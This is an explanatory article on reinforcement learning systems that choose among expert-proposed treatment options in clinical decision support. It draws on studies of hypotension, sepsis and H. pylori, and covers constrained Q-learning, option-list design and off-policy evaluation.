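# Reinforcement learning that chooses among expert-proposed options in clinical decision support

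## What it means for a learning system to choose from experts' options

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from the results of earlier decisions which action to take in which situation. It suits problems where one decision leads to the next and the outcome arrives late, as in much of medicine. An intensive care doctor, for example, adjusts drugs hour by hour and finds out days later whether the patient survived. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, reviewed 46 studies from 2014 to 2024, most of them in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health, and found that such research increased sharply after 2020. Little of this research has reached patients. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, reports that researchers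 mostly use old records to learn treatment rules and seldom test those rules in care.

A clinical decision support system is software that advises clinicians about a particular patient. In one design that uses reinforcement learning, experts supply a limited set of acceptable treatments, called the option list, and the learned part of the system, called the selector, picks one. In the strictest version, clinicians would propose the options for each patient at the bedside. Most of the evidence comes from looser versions, in which experts wrote the list in advance or researchers inferred it from what clinicians usually did.

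### One patient with low blood pressure

When a patient in intensive care has a dangerously low mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat), below 65 mmHg, doctors have four broad options: no treatment, fluids into a vein, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), or both fluids and a vasopressor. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a learning system around this choice from the records of 15,653 stays at a Boston hospital. Experts disagree about which option to choose. Guidelines recommend little beyond initial fluids, and among the studies that Zhang and colleagues cite, one supports earlier and heavier use of a vasopressor while another supports aggressive fluids first. Choosing among these four options is still a standard research task, most recently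 with newer records in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The *state* is what the system has on record about the patient at a given moment. Zhang and colleagues used 123 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatments, updated every hour for up to three days. An *action* is anything the system may recommend next, here one of the four options. Zhang and colleagues left out doses and particular drugs because they reasoned that these are easier to choose once a doctor has decided whether to give anything at all.

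The *reward* is the number that training maximises. Zhang and colleagues tried three. The simplest was 1 if the patient was alive 30 days after admission and 0 if not. Another scored the patient's blood pressure after each treatment. This reward comes sooner and depends more directly on what the doctors did, but blood pressure is only a stand-in for what the patient cares about.

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. Doctors have one too, even if nobody has written it down, and researchers can estimate it by counting the doctors' choices. In these records, the doctors gave no treatment in 83% of the hourly steps, a vasopressor alone in 12%, fluids alone in 3% and both in 2%. These figures are averages over all patients, whereas the *clinician policy*, which technical papers usually call the behaviour policy, gives separate proportions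 for each kind of patient.

The *value* of an option is the total reward expected from choosing it and then following a given policy. When the only reward is 1 for survival, value is close to the probability of survival. If 84 of every 100 patients in a certain state survive when they receive a vasopressor now and well-chosen treatment afterwards, the vasopressor has a value of about 0.84 in that state. If fluids have a value of 0.81, the selector chooses the vasopressor, even if fluids would raise blood pressure faster in the next hour.

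Writing *s* for the state, *a* for an option and *L(s)* for the option list in that state, the value of being in state *s* under the best policy that the list allows is

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in L(s)} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward and *P* is the probability that the patient moves to state *s′* next. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count a little less. Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.98 per step, so survival ten steps away is weighted by about 0.82. They solved an equation of this kind by starting from arbitrary values and applying it repeatedly until the values settled.

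The experts' list limits both the current choice and, through *V(s′)*, the later choices that the equation assumes. If a program learned its values over every possible treatment and applied the list only when choosing one, its value for an option would include the benefits of follow-up treatments that the experts do not allow.

A *bandit* is a simpler form of reinforcement learning that learns from the immediate result of each choice and ignores the effect on later states. The name comes from a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play, an example used in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002). Trying each machine costs money, and so does sticking with a bad one. For the patient with low blood pressure, a bandit rewarded for the next hour's pressure would favour fluids whenever they raised it fastest, regardless of their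 effect on the lungs a day later.

Programs that play games learn by trying moves millions of times. Nobody can do that with patients, so most medical work uses *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from past records alone. The main hazard, as Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, is that the program tends to overestimate the value of a treatment in states where the records hold no examples of it. A policy that picks the highest estimate will then drift towards the treatments with the least data. The remedy is to stay within the *support*, meaning the actions that clinicians took often enough in a given state to make their results possible to estimate.

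### Who proposes and who chooses

With full prescription, the system may recommend any action that its designers can encode, for any patient. Riachi and colleagues describe a 2017 sepsis study of this type by Raghu and colleagues, in which the learned policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severely ill patients. The reward penalised high organ-failure scores. Severely ill patients had high scores even when doctors treated them aggressively, so aggressive treatment looked bad. Because the records contained no severely ill patients whom doctors had left untreated, the program could not learn that leaving them untreated was worse.

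In this approach, experts propose options and the system chooses among them. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) give a simple example in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, using records of sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis. For rheumatoid arthritis, they grouped the drugs into eight treatment options. They fitted a decision tree that sorts patients into groups by how doctors tend to treat them, then kept the *k* most common treatments in each group. In one version of the method, the system recommends whichever of those treatments had the best average recorded outcome. This calculation is simpler than the equation above, but in both, many doctors' habits determine the options and outcomes determine the choice among them.

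Matsson and colleagues also describe a version that only shortlists, stopping one step earlier and leaving the clinician to pick among the *k* options. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) give the best-developed argument for shortlisting in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. If survival is the only reward, many treatments will look nearly equal, although they differ in side effects, cost or how the patient feels about them. So their system returns every option whose value falls within a chosen fraction of the best achievable. With a margin of 5% and a best value of 0.84, it keeps anything at or above roughly 0.80. Because the system no longer controls the choice, it has to calculate these values by assuming the worst later pick from the list, whereas a selector assumes the best.

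There is experimental evidence for shortlisting, though not from medicine. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. A trained program hid the moves it scored poorly, and the players had to choose among the rest. They did about 30% better than players without help and over 2% better than the program playing alone. The margin over the program matters more, since it means the humans added something. The result does not carry over to programs that select from a list of human-proposed options, because there the humans contribute before the program chooses, and a good final pick cannot make up for a poor list.

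### What the list buys and what it costs

The first benefit of a list is that the system cannot recommend a treatment the experts have ruled out. Designers could try to get the same effect by attaching a large penalty to forbidden treatments in the reward. Zhao advises against relying on that, because a program that maximises its total reward can accept a penalty in exchange for larger gains elsewhere. It cannot choose a treatment that is missing from the list, however large the gains. Engineers call this technique action masking, and game-playing programs commonly use it to block illegal moves.

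The strength of the guarantee depends on who makes the list of options. In the study of low blood pressure, an option was available only if at least 20 closely similar patients in the records had received it. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had set out an earlier version of this rule. For one group of patients, who had already received a lot of fluid and needed high levels of oxygen, the learned policy tended to recommend fluids and a vasopressor together. Zhang and colleagues point out that clinicians might well hesitate to do this for fear of fluid entering the lungs. The combination was on the list because doctors often gave it to patients who looked similar in the data, but a doctor proposing options for a particular patient might have left it out. A list inferred from records therefore gives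 a weaker guarantee, because it excludes only what doctors hardly ever do and may still include treatments that this patient's doctors would refuse.

The second gain is better evidence about each option. To estimate from records how a new policy would have done (*off-policy evaluation*), researchers give more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy recommends. If the policy is far from ordinary practice, only a few patients have any weight. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information. For the policies of Zhang and colleagues it was between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for the clinician policy, and they put it at a few hundred or fewer for other recent attempts on the same data. Matsson and colleagues obtained usable estimates for their common-treatment policies, which were on average somewhat better than current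 practice, but their estimates for policies learned by ordinary offline reinforcement learning were too variable to support much of a conclusion. A larger effective sample size makes an estimate less variable but does not correct for unrecorded factors that influenced treatment.

Review also becomes easier, and the low blood pressure study is most persuasive on this point. Its method looks for situations where doctors treat similar patients differently, and makes recommendations only there. That reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 groups of patients, few enough for clinicians to read every recommendation and raise objections. In the two groups with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three learned policies recommended no treatment, although doctors were split. Perhaps those patients would have died under any treatment, and the program had found no benefit in giving one. Restricting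 the program to the list of options could not have prevented this recommendation, because "no treatment" was a legitimate option, but a person reading the 19 recommendations flagged it for discussion.

A selector that chooses among experts' options cannot find a treatment that nobody proposed. If it knew the true value of every treatment, restricting its choices could never help, because the best option on a shortened list is never better than the best on the full list. The case for restriction rests entirely on the selector having to work with estimates, which are worst for treatments outside common practice. Restriction therefore does little harm where current practice already includes a good treatment and doctors disagree about when to use it, as with fluids and vasopressors, but it does a lot of harm where all the doctors are making the same mistake. How finely the list divides treatments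 also matters, because a selector with four broad options cannot discover that a smaller dose would have worked better.

### Where the idea comes from

Bandit theory has studied learners that take expert advice since *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995). In the usual version, described in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Infinitely Many Experts* (2021), each expert gives a probability for every action, and the learner combines these probabilities and draws an action from the result. The experts can be people or computer models, and the learner gradually finds out whose advice leads to better results. The formulas for doing this matter mainly for systems that learn while treating patients. In separate work on safety, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed restricting a powerful question-answering system to a list of allowed answers,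 and warned that individually harmless answers might do harm in combination.

The medical precursor is the AI Clinician, a system for sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions and tested it on the records of 79,073 more. They used 48 variables to sort patients into 750 states at four-hour steps. The program had 25 possible actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. It received 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. They restricted the program to actions that clinicians took frequently and dropped any move from one state to another that occurred fewer than five times in the data.

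Even so, the program's advice differed considerably from practice. Patients in the test records received vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have received them 30% of the time under the program's policy. Even when each action a program chooses is one that some clinicians take in that state, the overall course of care can be one that no clinician gives.

After critics questioned the system's safety, its developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They stressed that the system was restricted to common decisions, and reported that in 513 of the 750 states it recommended an action that more than 5% of clinicians had taken. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, 5% or fewer had taken the recommended action. This leaves a practical difficulty for later designers, because actions described as "frequently" chosen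 can still be rare. The developers also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device. Bedside studies of it have followed since the 2018 design.

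## Deciding where the options come from

The AI Clinician took its options from past records, but there are other sources. Clinicians can propose options for each patient, or experts can write a library in advance. Designers can also copy a guideline or a formulary (the list of medicines that a hospital or insurer agrees to supply), or train a model to imitate clinicians and use its predictions as options. Anyone judging such a system needs to know who takes responsibility for each option and how an outdated one would be removed.

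| Source of the list | Who vouches for an option | How it goes out of date | Is "expert-proposed" fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians proposing for this patient | The treating team | Only as the team's own knowledge does | Yes |
| A library written in advance | A panel, for a type of patient | It stands still until the panel meets again | Yes, but somebody must still check the individual |
| Guidelines and formularies | A committee, for a whole population | Practice moves on between editions | Mostly for guidelines, only partly for formularies |
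| Treatments often given in similar recorded cases | Nobody in particular: many doctors each chose it for some patient | Old habits keep counting, and new treatments start from zero | Loosely: "clinician-used" is more accurate |
| A model that imitates clinicians | Nobody, unless clinicians review its output | It repeats old practice until somebody retrains it | No, without that review |

### Lists that people write

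No one appears to have run a trial with patients in which clinicians propose options for each person and a learned selector picks one. A limited search of medical and computer science papers in late 2026 found none. One obstacle is training the selector, because old records show which treatment a doctor gave but not which others the doctor would have accepted. Designers therefore have to start collecting proposals, or train the selector on lists from another source and hope those match what clinicians would propose.

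The most similar design is a trial in which the final pick is random. *The Personalised Randomized Controlled Trial* (Lee, Turner and colleagues, 2023) describes it for infections that resist many antibiotics, where allergies, kidney disease or the particular bacterium rule out different drugs for different people. Doctors list the treatments they judge suitable for each patient, and the trial draws one with equal probability. In the paper's example, one patient could receive nine of the ten treatments and another only four. The trial produces a ranking of treatments that doctors can apply to the next patient's list. The design doesn't adapt as results come in, but random picks would give a later selector less biased evidence than old records do, because among patients with the same list, the doctor's preferences don't affect who gets which drug.

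NeoSep1, a trial of antibiotics for newborn babies with sepsis, uses this design. Its public registry entry, ISRCTN's *NeoSep1* (2022), gives a target of 3,060 babies in Africa and Asia and an end date of 2028. Its lists are less personal than the design allows, because the investigators define them in advance for each hospital and type of newborn. A baby could originally join if at least two of the options were suitable, but since February 2025 every option on the relevant list has to be suitable. The bedside clinician can accept or refuse the list but cannot edit it, so the options in effect come from a library.

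Trials in a single patient come close to having a learning method choose among expert-proposed options. The patient alternates between treatments and may help to choose which ones to compare, as *Exploring the Potential for Collaborative Use of an App-Based Platform* describes. Researchers have proposed letting a learning method decide which treatment comes next, according to *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*. One such method, Thompson sampling, chooses treatments according to each one's estimated chance of being the best. If the doctor and patient drew up the list of treatments together, the method would be choosing among options proposed for that patient. This would suit only lasting conditions in which a treatment works quickly and wears off.

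If experts write a library of options in advance, they can debate each one without a patient waiting. The options in existing libraries range from text-message nudges to types of therapy session. The experts then attach conditions to the options, so that the list of available options, *L(s)*, depends on the state *s*. *Medical Knowledge Integration into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2024) sets out the mathematics in this form and requires every state's list to contain at least one option. A real library may have no suitable option for a patient with several allergies and failing kidneys, so the designer needs a safeguard for such cases.

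Committees base guidelines on published evidence, but guidelines can become outdated. *Determining sample size in a personalized randomized controlled (PRACTical) trial* (Turner, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how experts adapted World Health Organization (WHO) advice when planning the NeoSep1 trial. They started with eight antibiotic regimens and expected to need three lists. The list for countries that mostly still followed the WHO had five regimens, including the recommended ampicillin with gentamicin. Where resistance was moderate, the list had six regimens, but neither of the two the WHO recommended. Where resistance was high, it had only three. A designer who copied the guideline into every hospital's system would have offered some babies drugs that local experts no longer considered acceptable. A selector can also make its own options less effective, because resistance to an antibiotic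 grows as doctors use it more (ISRCTN).

A formulary lists the drugs that the pharmacy can supply at an acceptable price. It is worth checking, but a drug's listing doesn't mean that anyone has judged whether it suits the patient.

### Lists that come from records

*Helicobacter pylori* is a stomach bacterium that causes ulcers and most stomach cancers. Doctors treat it with at least two antibiotics, a drug that suppresses stomach acid, and sometimes bismuth. Higgins, Nyssen and colleagues (2025) trained a selector on a European registry to choose a patient's first course of treatment (*The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment*). The reward was 1 if the treatment cleared the infection and −1 if it did not. The system is a bandit, meaning that it does not account for later decisions.

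Higgins and colleagues kept the 52,801 of the registry's 73,313 patients who were having their first treatment and completed it. They then removed every treatment with fewer than 500 recorded cases, along with the patients who had received it. That left 23 options and 38,049 patients, so about 28% of the eligible patients had received a treatment too rare to list. The threshold was 500 because the neural network needed roughly that many cases per treatment to train stably, not because of a clinical judgement.

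One regimen left off the list was bismuth, tetracycline, metronidazole and an acid suppressant, which Higgins and colleagues describe as widely adopted and effective. The list included Pylera, a capsule that combines the same two antibiotics with bismuth. It also included older regimens of two antibiotics and an acid suppressant, although resistance to clarithromycin, the antibiotic they usually rely on, had reached as much as 23% in the registry. The selector scored these older regimens at 0.85 to 0.86 on average, against 0.92 for Pylera. Higgins and colleagues also trained the system repeatedly on different portions of the data, which gave 50 recommendations per patient. Older regimens never made up most of any patient's 50 recommendations, so including these outdated options did little visible harm.

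Treatment succeeded in 94.1% of patients whose doctor had made the same choice as the selector, compared with 88.1% of the other patients. The first group included only 2,988 patients, and doctors had not assigned treatments at random, so the six-point difference is not an estimate of how much the system would improve treatment success. In a separate set of 7,186 patients, the doctor and the selector made the same choice for only 128. Higgins and colleagues write that nobody should yet use the system to treat new patients.

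The options on this list are "expert-proposed" only in a loose sense. Doctors had prescribed each one at least 500 times across the registry, but not necessarily to patients similar to the one being treated. A regimen containing amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, could qualify because doctors had prescribed it to patients without a penicillin allergy. The network then scored all 23 options for every patient. It took allergies into account only as one of the patient's characteristics, and no rule excluded options because of them.

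Matsson and colleagues came closer to endorsement by counting treatments within groups of patients whom doctors tend to treat alike. In his thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, Matsson (2025) argues that standardising frequent treatments may reduce unjustified variation between doctors. This is a benefit when the majority is right, but a treatment can also be common because it is cheap, because doctors learned it in training or because last year's guideline recommended it. The records can also mislead because, as Zhao points out, a recorded "action" may be an order for a drug and not its delivery.

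Options can also come less directly from clinicians, through a model trained to imitate them. The model assigns every treatment a probability, even for a patient unlike anyone in the records, and the designer lists the most probable ones. Matsson and colleagues use decision trees, which are simple enough for a doctor to read through. Neural networks and language models can also propose options but are harder to check. For rheumatoid arthritis, a standard tree mostly learned that patients stay on the drug they already take, so Matsson and colleagues trained one tree to predict whether a patient would switch and another to predict the new drug. Without a step like this, a list can accurately predict what doctors will do but offer hardly any choice.

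### How the list caps performance

Suppose that 80% of patients would survive if each received the best possible treatment, and 77% if each received the best option on the list. The selector sometimes picks wrongly and reaches 75%. Clinicians choosing from the same list reach 72%. The selector falls five points short of the best possible result:

$$80 - 75 = \underbrace{(80 - 77)}_{\text{lost to the list}} + \underbrace{(77 - 75)}_{\text{lost to the selector}} = 3 + 2$$

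More data and better training can recover at most the two points. The other three require a better list, however good the selector becomes.

A study comparing the selector with these clinicians would find a gain of three points. It would not measure the three points lost to the list, because both the selector and the clinicians chose from that list. If clinicians who may prescribe anything reach 76%, a hospital that replaced free prescribing with this system would lower survival by one point, even though the selector is better than its doctors at choosing from the list. An evaluation therefore needs to compare the selector with usual care as well as with clinicians restricted to the list.

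Turner and colleagues measured how much choosing better from a list of options could reduce deaths. For each list, they took the average death rate across its options, which is what a random pick would give, and subtracted the rate under the option that the trial ranked first. In simulations where death rates varied from 10% to 20% between regimens, rankings from a trial of 100 babies achieved 14% of the reduction possible from always choosing the best option on the list, and rankings from a trial of 10,000 achieved 96%. If the best antibiotic were missing from every list, a trial could still score 100% on this measure, and the score would not reveal the omission.

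### Getting the best option onto the list

Suppose that one expert's proposals include the best option for 70% of patients. Three experts who make their mistakes independently will all miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so their pooled list includes it 97.3% of the time. Three experts who think alike miss it for the same patients and still reach only 70%. For *n* independent experts who each succeed with probability *p*, the coverage is

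$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If missing the best option lowers survival by ten points on average, one expert's misses lower it by three points, as in the example above. Three independent experts would reduce that loss to about 0.3 points.

Real experts fall in between. If they think alike about half of the patients and independently about the rest, three experts reach about 84% and five reach only 85%. A doctor from another specialty, or from a hospital with different habits, would probably help more than two extra colleagues from the same ward. Experts should write down their proposals before hearing anyone else's.

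The same arithmetic applies to records. If the doctors who wrote ten thousand prescriptions were all following one guideline, those prescriptions may amount to little more than one opinion. Matsson and colleagues assume that their data come from many practitioners, whose collective knowledge the method can use, but having many practitioners helps only to the extent that they decide independently.

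### How long the list should be

Pooling proposals makes the list longer, and every extra option makes the selector more likely to choose one that looked beneficial only by chance. Matsson and colleagues tried lists of the one, two or three most common treatments for sepsis. They scored each policy on a scale from −100 (every patient died) to 100 (every patient survived). The doctors' actual care scored 71.6.

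| Treatments on the list | Score if doctors choose in their usual proportions | Effective sample size | Score if the best recorded outcome decides | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.1 | 64.1 | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| 2 | 74.6 | 277.7 | 80.7 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 75.1 | 628.9 | 85.3 | 6.9 |

A longer list brings the policy closer to current practice and makes the estimate more reliable when doctors choose, but it lets the policy move further from current practice when recorded outcomes decide. The apparent best result in the table, a score of 85.3, rests on the equivalent of about seven patients. On the same test, a policy that picked treatments at random scored 97.9 with an effective sample size of 1.6, so a high score on so little data is no reason to prefer the longer list.

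Very short lists also cause problems. When Turner and colleagues cut their simulated lists to three or four regimens, the top-ranked regimen beat a random pick noticeably less often, because each list allowed fewer direct comparisons. These results do not establish a single right length. A reasonable rule is to add an option only if experts think it would be the best choice for a recognisable group of patients, not merely to add variety.

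### What counts as one option

Two entries that describe the same treatment should become one. Otherwise a random comparator will pick that treatment twice as often as any other. Splitting a treatment can also remove it from the options. Under a rule like that of Higgins and colleagues, if a regimen had 450 recorded cases at ten days and 450 at fourteen, both entries would miss the threshold of 500, even though the regimen has 900 cases in total.

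Distinct treatments with nearly equal results need a different approach. For 65.5% of patients, more than half of the *H. pylori* recommendations were for a bismuth therapy. When Higgins and colleagues counted the two bismuth therapies separately, Pylera won a majority for 30.4% of patients and the other therapy for 18.1%. For the remaining 17%, bismuth therapy had a majority but neither kind did. Merging the two would be a mistake because the other therapy contains amoxicillin, so a patient with a penicillin allergy can take only Pylera. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) point out that a single recommendation is somewhat arbitrary when the data cannot separate the treatments, which can undermine trust. They propose returning all the treatments that remain in contention. A selector that must name one can still report the tie.

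Grouping doses gives each option more cases but hides differences between the doses. Higgins and colleagues put 10, 20 and 40 mg of the acid suppressant omeprazole into a single "standard or low" class, although they acknowledged well-documented differences between low and standard doses. The success rate for such an option is an average over the doses doctors happened to give, but a new patient will receive only one of them. Higgins and colleagues put another 11,810 patients, who had no usable dose on record, in a separate category. The system then recommended this unspecified dose for some patients, although no doctor can prescribe it. The recorded success rates also cover only patients who completed treatment, and a doctor who prescribes a bismuth regimen with four doses a day cannot guarantee that the patient will take them all.

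"Do nothing" belongs on the list whenever a competent clinician would consider it, as with low blood pressure. It needs as exact a description as any drug, such as "no change for an hour, then measure again", so that the selector can learn about it. For a patient with arthritis, "continue the current drug" and "stop all drugs" are different options, and a label such as "no action" would not distinguish between them. Doing nothing is not an option in NeoSep1, because a baby can join only if doctors already plan to give intravenous antibiotics.

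"None of these" differs from the other options because it has no outcome of its own. If the selector could choose it as a treatment, its value would be the average result of whatever clinicians did next. It works better outside the list, as a form of deferral. Experts and treating clinicians should also be able to give this answer and write down what they would have preferred. Counting these answers won't measure how much is lost by restricting choices to the list, but the answers will show which patients the list fails and which options to consider adding.

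## Training the selector on past records

The selector needs a value for every option on the list, but a past record shows only what followed the treatment the patient received. *Q-learning*, which most medical studies of reinforcement learning use in some form, estimates the missing values from many patients' records. Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action in a given state.

### From recorded steps to values

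Researchers first cut each patient's record into steps. A step consists of the state *s*, the treatment *a* that the doctor gave, the reward *r* and the next state *s′*. The program gives every treatment in every state an arbitrary starting value. It then goes through the recorded steps many times, and at each one it moves the value of the recorded treatment part of the way towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a' \in L(s')} Q(s',a') \Big]$$

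The learning rate α sets how far the value moves toward the target. The target, in square brackets, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best *listed* option in the next state. Suppose a vasopressor has a value of 0.70 in some state, and a recorded patient who received it moved to a state whose best listed option has a value of 0.76. With no immediate reward, a discount factor of 0.98 and a learning rate of 0.1, the target is 0.745 and the new value is 0.704. The last step has no next state, so its target is 1 if the patient survived and 0 if not. Survival therefore affects the values of final decisions first, and repeated passes through the records extend its effect to earlier ones.

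*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) proposed the update in this form for self-driving cars, where the list contains the manoeuvres that traffic and safety rules allow. The update is not specific to driving, but the designer must know *L(s′)* for every later state in the records. That is easy when a rule determines the list. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) chose among 13 options for type 2 diabetes and ruled out four of them in certain patients: metformin and SGLT2 inhibitors when the kidneys work poorly, GLP-1 drugs after pancreatitis, and sulphonylureas above the age of 70. A program can apply such rules to a patient treated ten years ago. Old records don't show which options experts would have proposed at the bedside, so a designer who wants to use expert-proposed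 lists has to predict them with a model.

Some recorded treatments will not be on the experts' list. If the program stores its values in a simple table, steps with these treatments do no harm, because they update values that the program will never use. The program can still learn from the steps before and after them.

### Why a check at the end is not enough

Suppose the records give the following estimates for a patient with low blood pressure. The last column is a rough standard error, calculated as if each estimate were a plain survival rate.

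| Option | Recorded cases | Estimated value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 200 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Fluids | 150 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Vasopressor | 90 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Fluids and vasopressor | 3 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

An unrestricted learner picks the combination, which doctors gave to three patients. The survival rate among three patients can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so a value of 0.85 must come mostly from a model that used data from other patients. If the designer requires at least 20 cases for an option, the selector can't choose the combination and picks the vasopressor instead.

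If the designer applies that requirement only when the selector makes its recommendation, the selector may already have learned values that depend on options the requirement blocks. Suppose that, one step earlier, treatment X leads to the state in the table and treatment Y leads to another state, whose best option has a well-supported value of 0.80. A selector trained without the requirement values X at 0.98 × 0.85 = 0.83 and Y at 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.78, so it recommends X. When the patient reaches the state in the table, the requirement blocks the combination and leaves the vasopressor, worth 0.76. The patient would have done better with Y. A selector that applied the requirement in every update would have valued X at 0.98 × 0.76 = 0.74 and chosen Y.

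Kalweit and colleagues use a small artificial problem to show that restricting Q-learning's updates can give a better result than checking only the final choice. Ordinary Q-learning takes a forbidden route worth 3 points. A check at the final choice blocks that route, but only after the program has entered a branch where the best permitted result is 1 point. Restricting the updates leads to the best permitted route, worth 2 points. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) applies a similar principle to states, confining every part of learning, including the target, to a safe set.

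Applying expert rules only at the final choice matters more when the learner often recommends actions that are off the list. Nambiar and colleagues applied their diabetes rules this way. With conservative Q-learning, a method that lowers the values of rarely recorded actions, the unchecked recommendations already obeyed each rule in 98.7 to 99.7% of cases. The check therefore barely changed the policy, and its estimated score moved from 3.65 to 3.70. With an ordinary deep Q-learning method, compliance was only 88 to 94%. They also prove a loose upper limit on the loss from checking late, which multiplies the chance of an off-list recommendation by the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.98, even a 1% chance puts the limit at half the range or more. Their measured results are more reassuring than their theorem, but only for a learner that stays close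 to recorded practice and doctors who mostly follow the rules.

Even among estimates that meet the minimum count of 20, the best one may rank first by chance. In the table, the vasopressor beats fluids by 0.02, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 0.06. It would take about 3,750 cases of each treatment for a difference of 0.02 to equal two standard errors.

The experts' list and the support in the records are also different restrictions, though many designs merge them. Experts may consider the combination reasonable for this patient, but the minimum count removes it because the records contain too few cases to estimate how well it works. This lack of data is not evidence of harm. A designer should therefore store both the options that experts accept and the subset with enough cases, and let the selector rank only that subset. Clinicians can then see that an acceptable option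 is missing from the ranking for lack of data.

### Choosing only where doctors disagree

In their study of low blood pressure, Zhang and colleagues derived both restrictions from the records. Their main difficulty was deciding which patients were similar enough to compare. A classifier picked the 20 features that best predicted doctors' choices, and clinicians added others they considered important. A second model then weighted these features so that patients whom doctors tended to treat alike counted as close neighbours. A state became a decision point if two or more options passed the test of 20 similar patients.

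The program then grouped these points into regions. It split a region if patients on different treatments within it differed by more than about one standard deviation on any feature, because the doctors may have been treating two kinds of patient. It also split regions that many patients left and re-entered within three steps. Otherwise, a learner can find a policy that keeps patients cycling between regions in the model, so that they never reach the point where some of them die.

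That left 19 regions. Zhang and colleagues removed all other hours from the records and learned values for moves from one region to the next. Doctors' usual care continued between regions, so the value of an option includes what doctors normally did afterwards. The program merged consecutive hours in the same region into one decision, so a patient who received fluids at first and a vasopressor three hours later while in one region counts as having received both. Patients who stay in a region longer have more time to receive both treatments, so the recorded result of "both" is hard to interpret as the result of a single choice.

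Training used 11,739 stays, and testing used the remaining 3,914. About 11% of all patients died in hospital within 30 days. The score below combines blood pressure during the stay with survival at the end, and values nearer zero are better.

| Policy | Score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Trained on blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Trained on estimated risk of death | −0.48 | 785 |
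| Trained on survival | −0.30 | 705 |

All three learned policies scored better than clinical practice. Blood pressure makes up part of the score, so the survival policy's gain of 0.37 can't be read as a gain in survival.

The policies trained to raise blood pressure and to reduce mortality advised no treatment in the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure. Such a score can hide whether such advice is sound. These patients also had high lactate, a sign that their tissues were short of oxygen. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may have been beyond help, but doctors may also have given drugs to the patients who were visibly getting worse and held back from those who looked steadier, for reasons missing from the data. Treatment would then look useless or harmful even if it helped. To find out why doctors had departed from the program's advice, the researchers read the notes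 of 50 patients from across the study. The notes contained plans, such as weaning a patient off a vasopressor, but no reasons for particular choices.

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of this approach with a mathematical guarantee. An option qualifies if it meets a minimum number of recorded cases and its estimated value is no lower than the average value of what doctors did in that state. In the example above, the doctors' average is 0.73. With a minimum of 50 cases, fluids and the vasopressor qualify, and the selector picks the vasopressor. With a minimum of 100, only fluids qualify. With a minimum of 160, the only option with enough cases is no treatment, but its value is below the doctors' average, so the selector defers to the clinician.

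If *N* is the minimum count, *C* is the number of state and option pairs that reach it, and *V*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible value, then with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy falls short of the doctors' by no more than

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{C}{\delta}}$$

In the formula, the possible loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the minimum count and grows only slowly with the number of pairs that the system may choose from. But the limit it gives is too loose to be useful to a hospital. For 19 regions with four options each, a discount factor of 0.98, a minimum of 20 cases and 95% confidence, the possible loss is about 30, on a scale where survival is worth 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take more than seven million cases of each option.

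On intensive care records of low blood pressure, with a minimum of 50 cases, the method of Sharma and colleagues deferred more than 95% of the time. Of the four methods they compared, it was the only one with a higher estimated value than the doctors'. This version looked only one decision ahead and assumed that doctors would carry on as usual afterwards. A selector trained this way makes no recommendation for most of the day, which suits a ward where most hourly decisions are routine.

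### Choosing among the usual treatments

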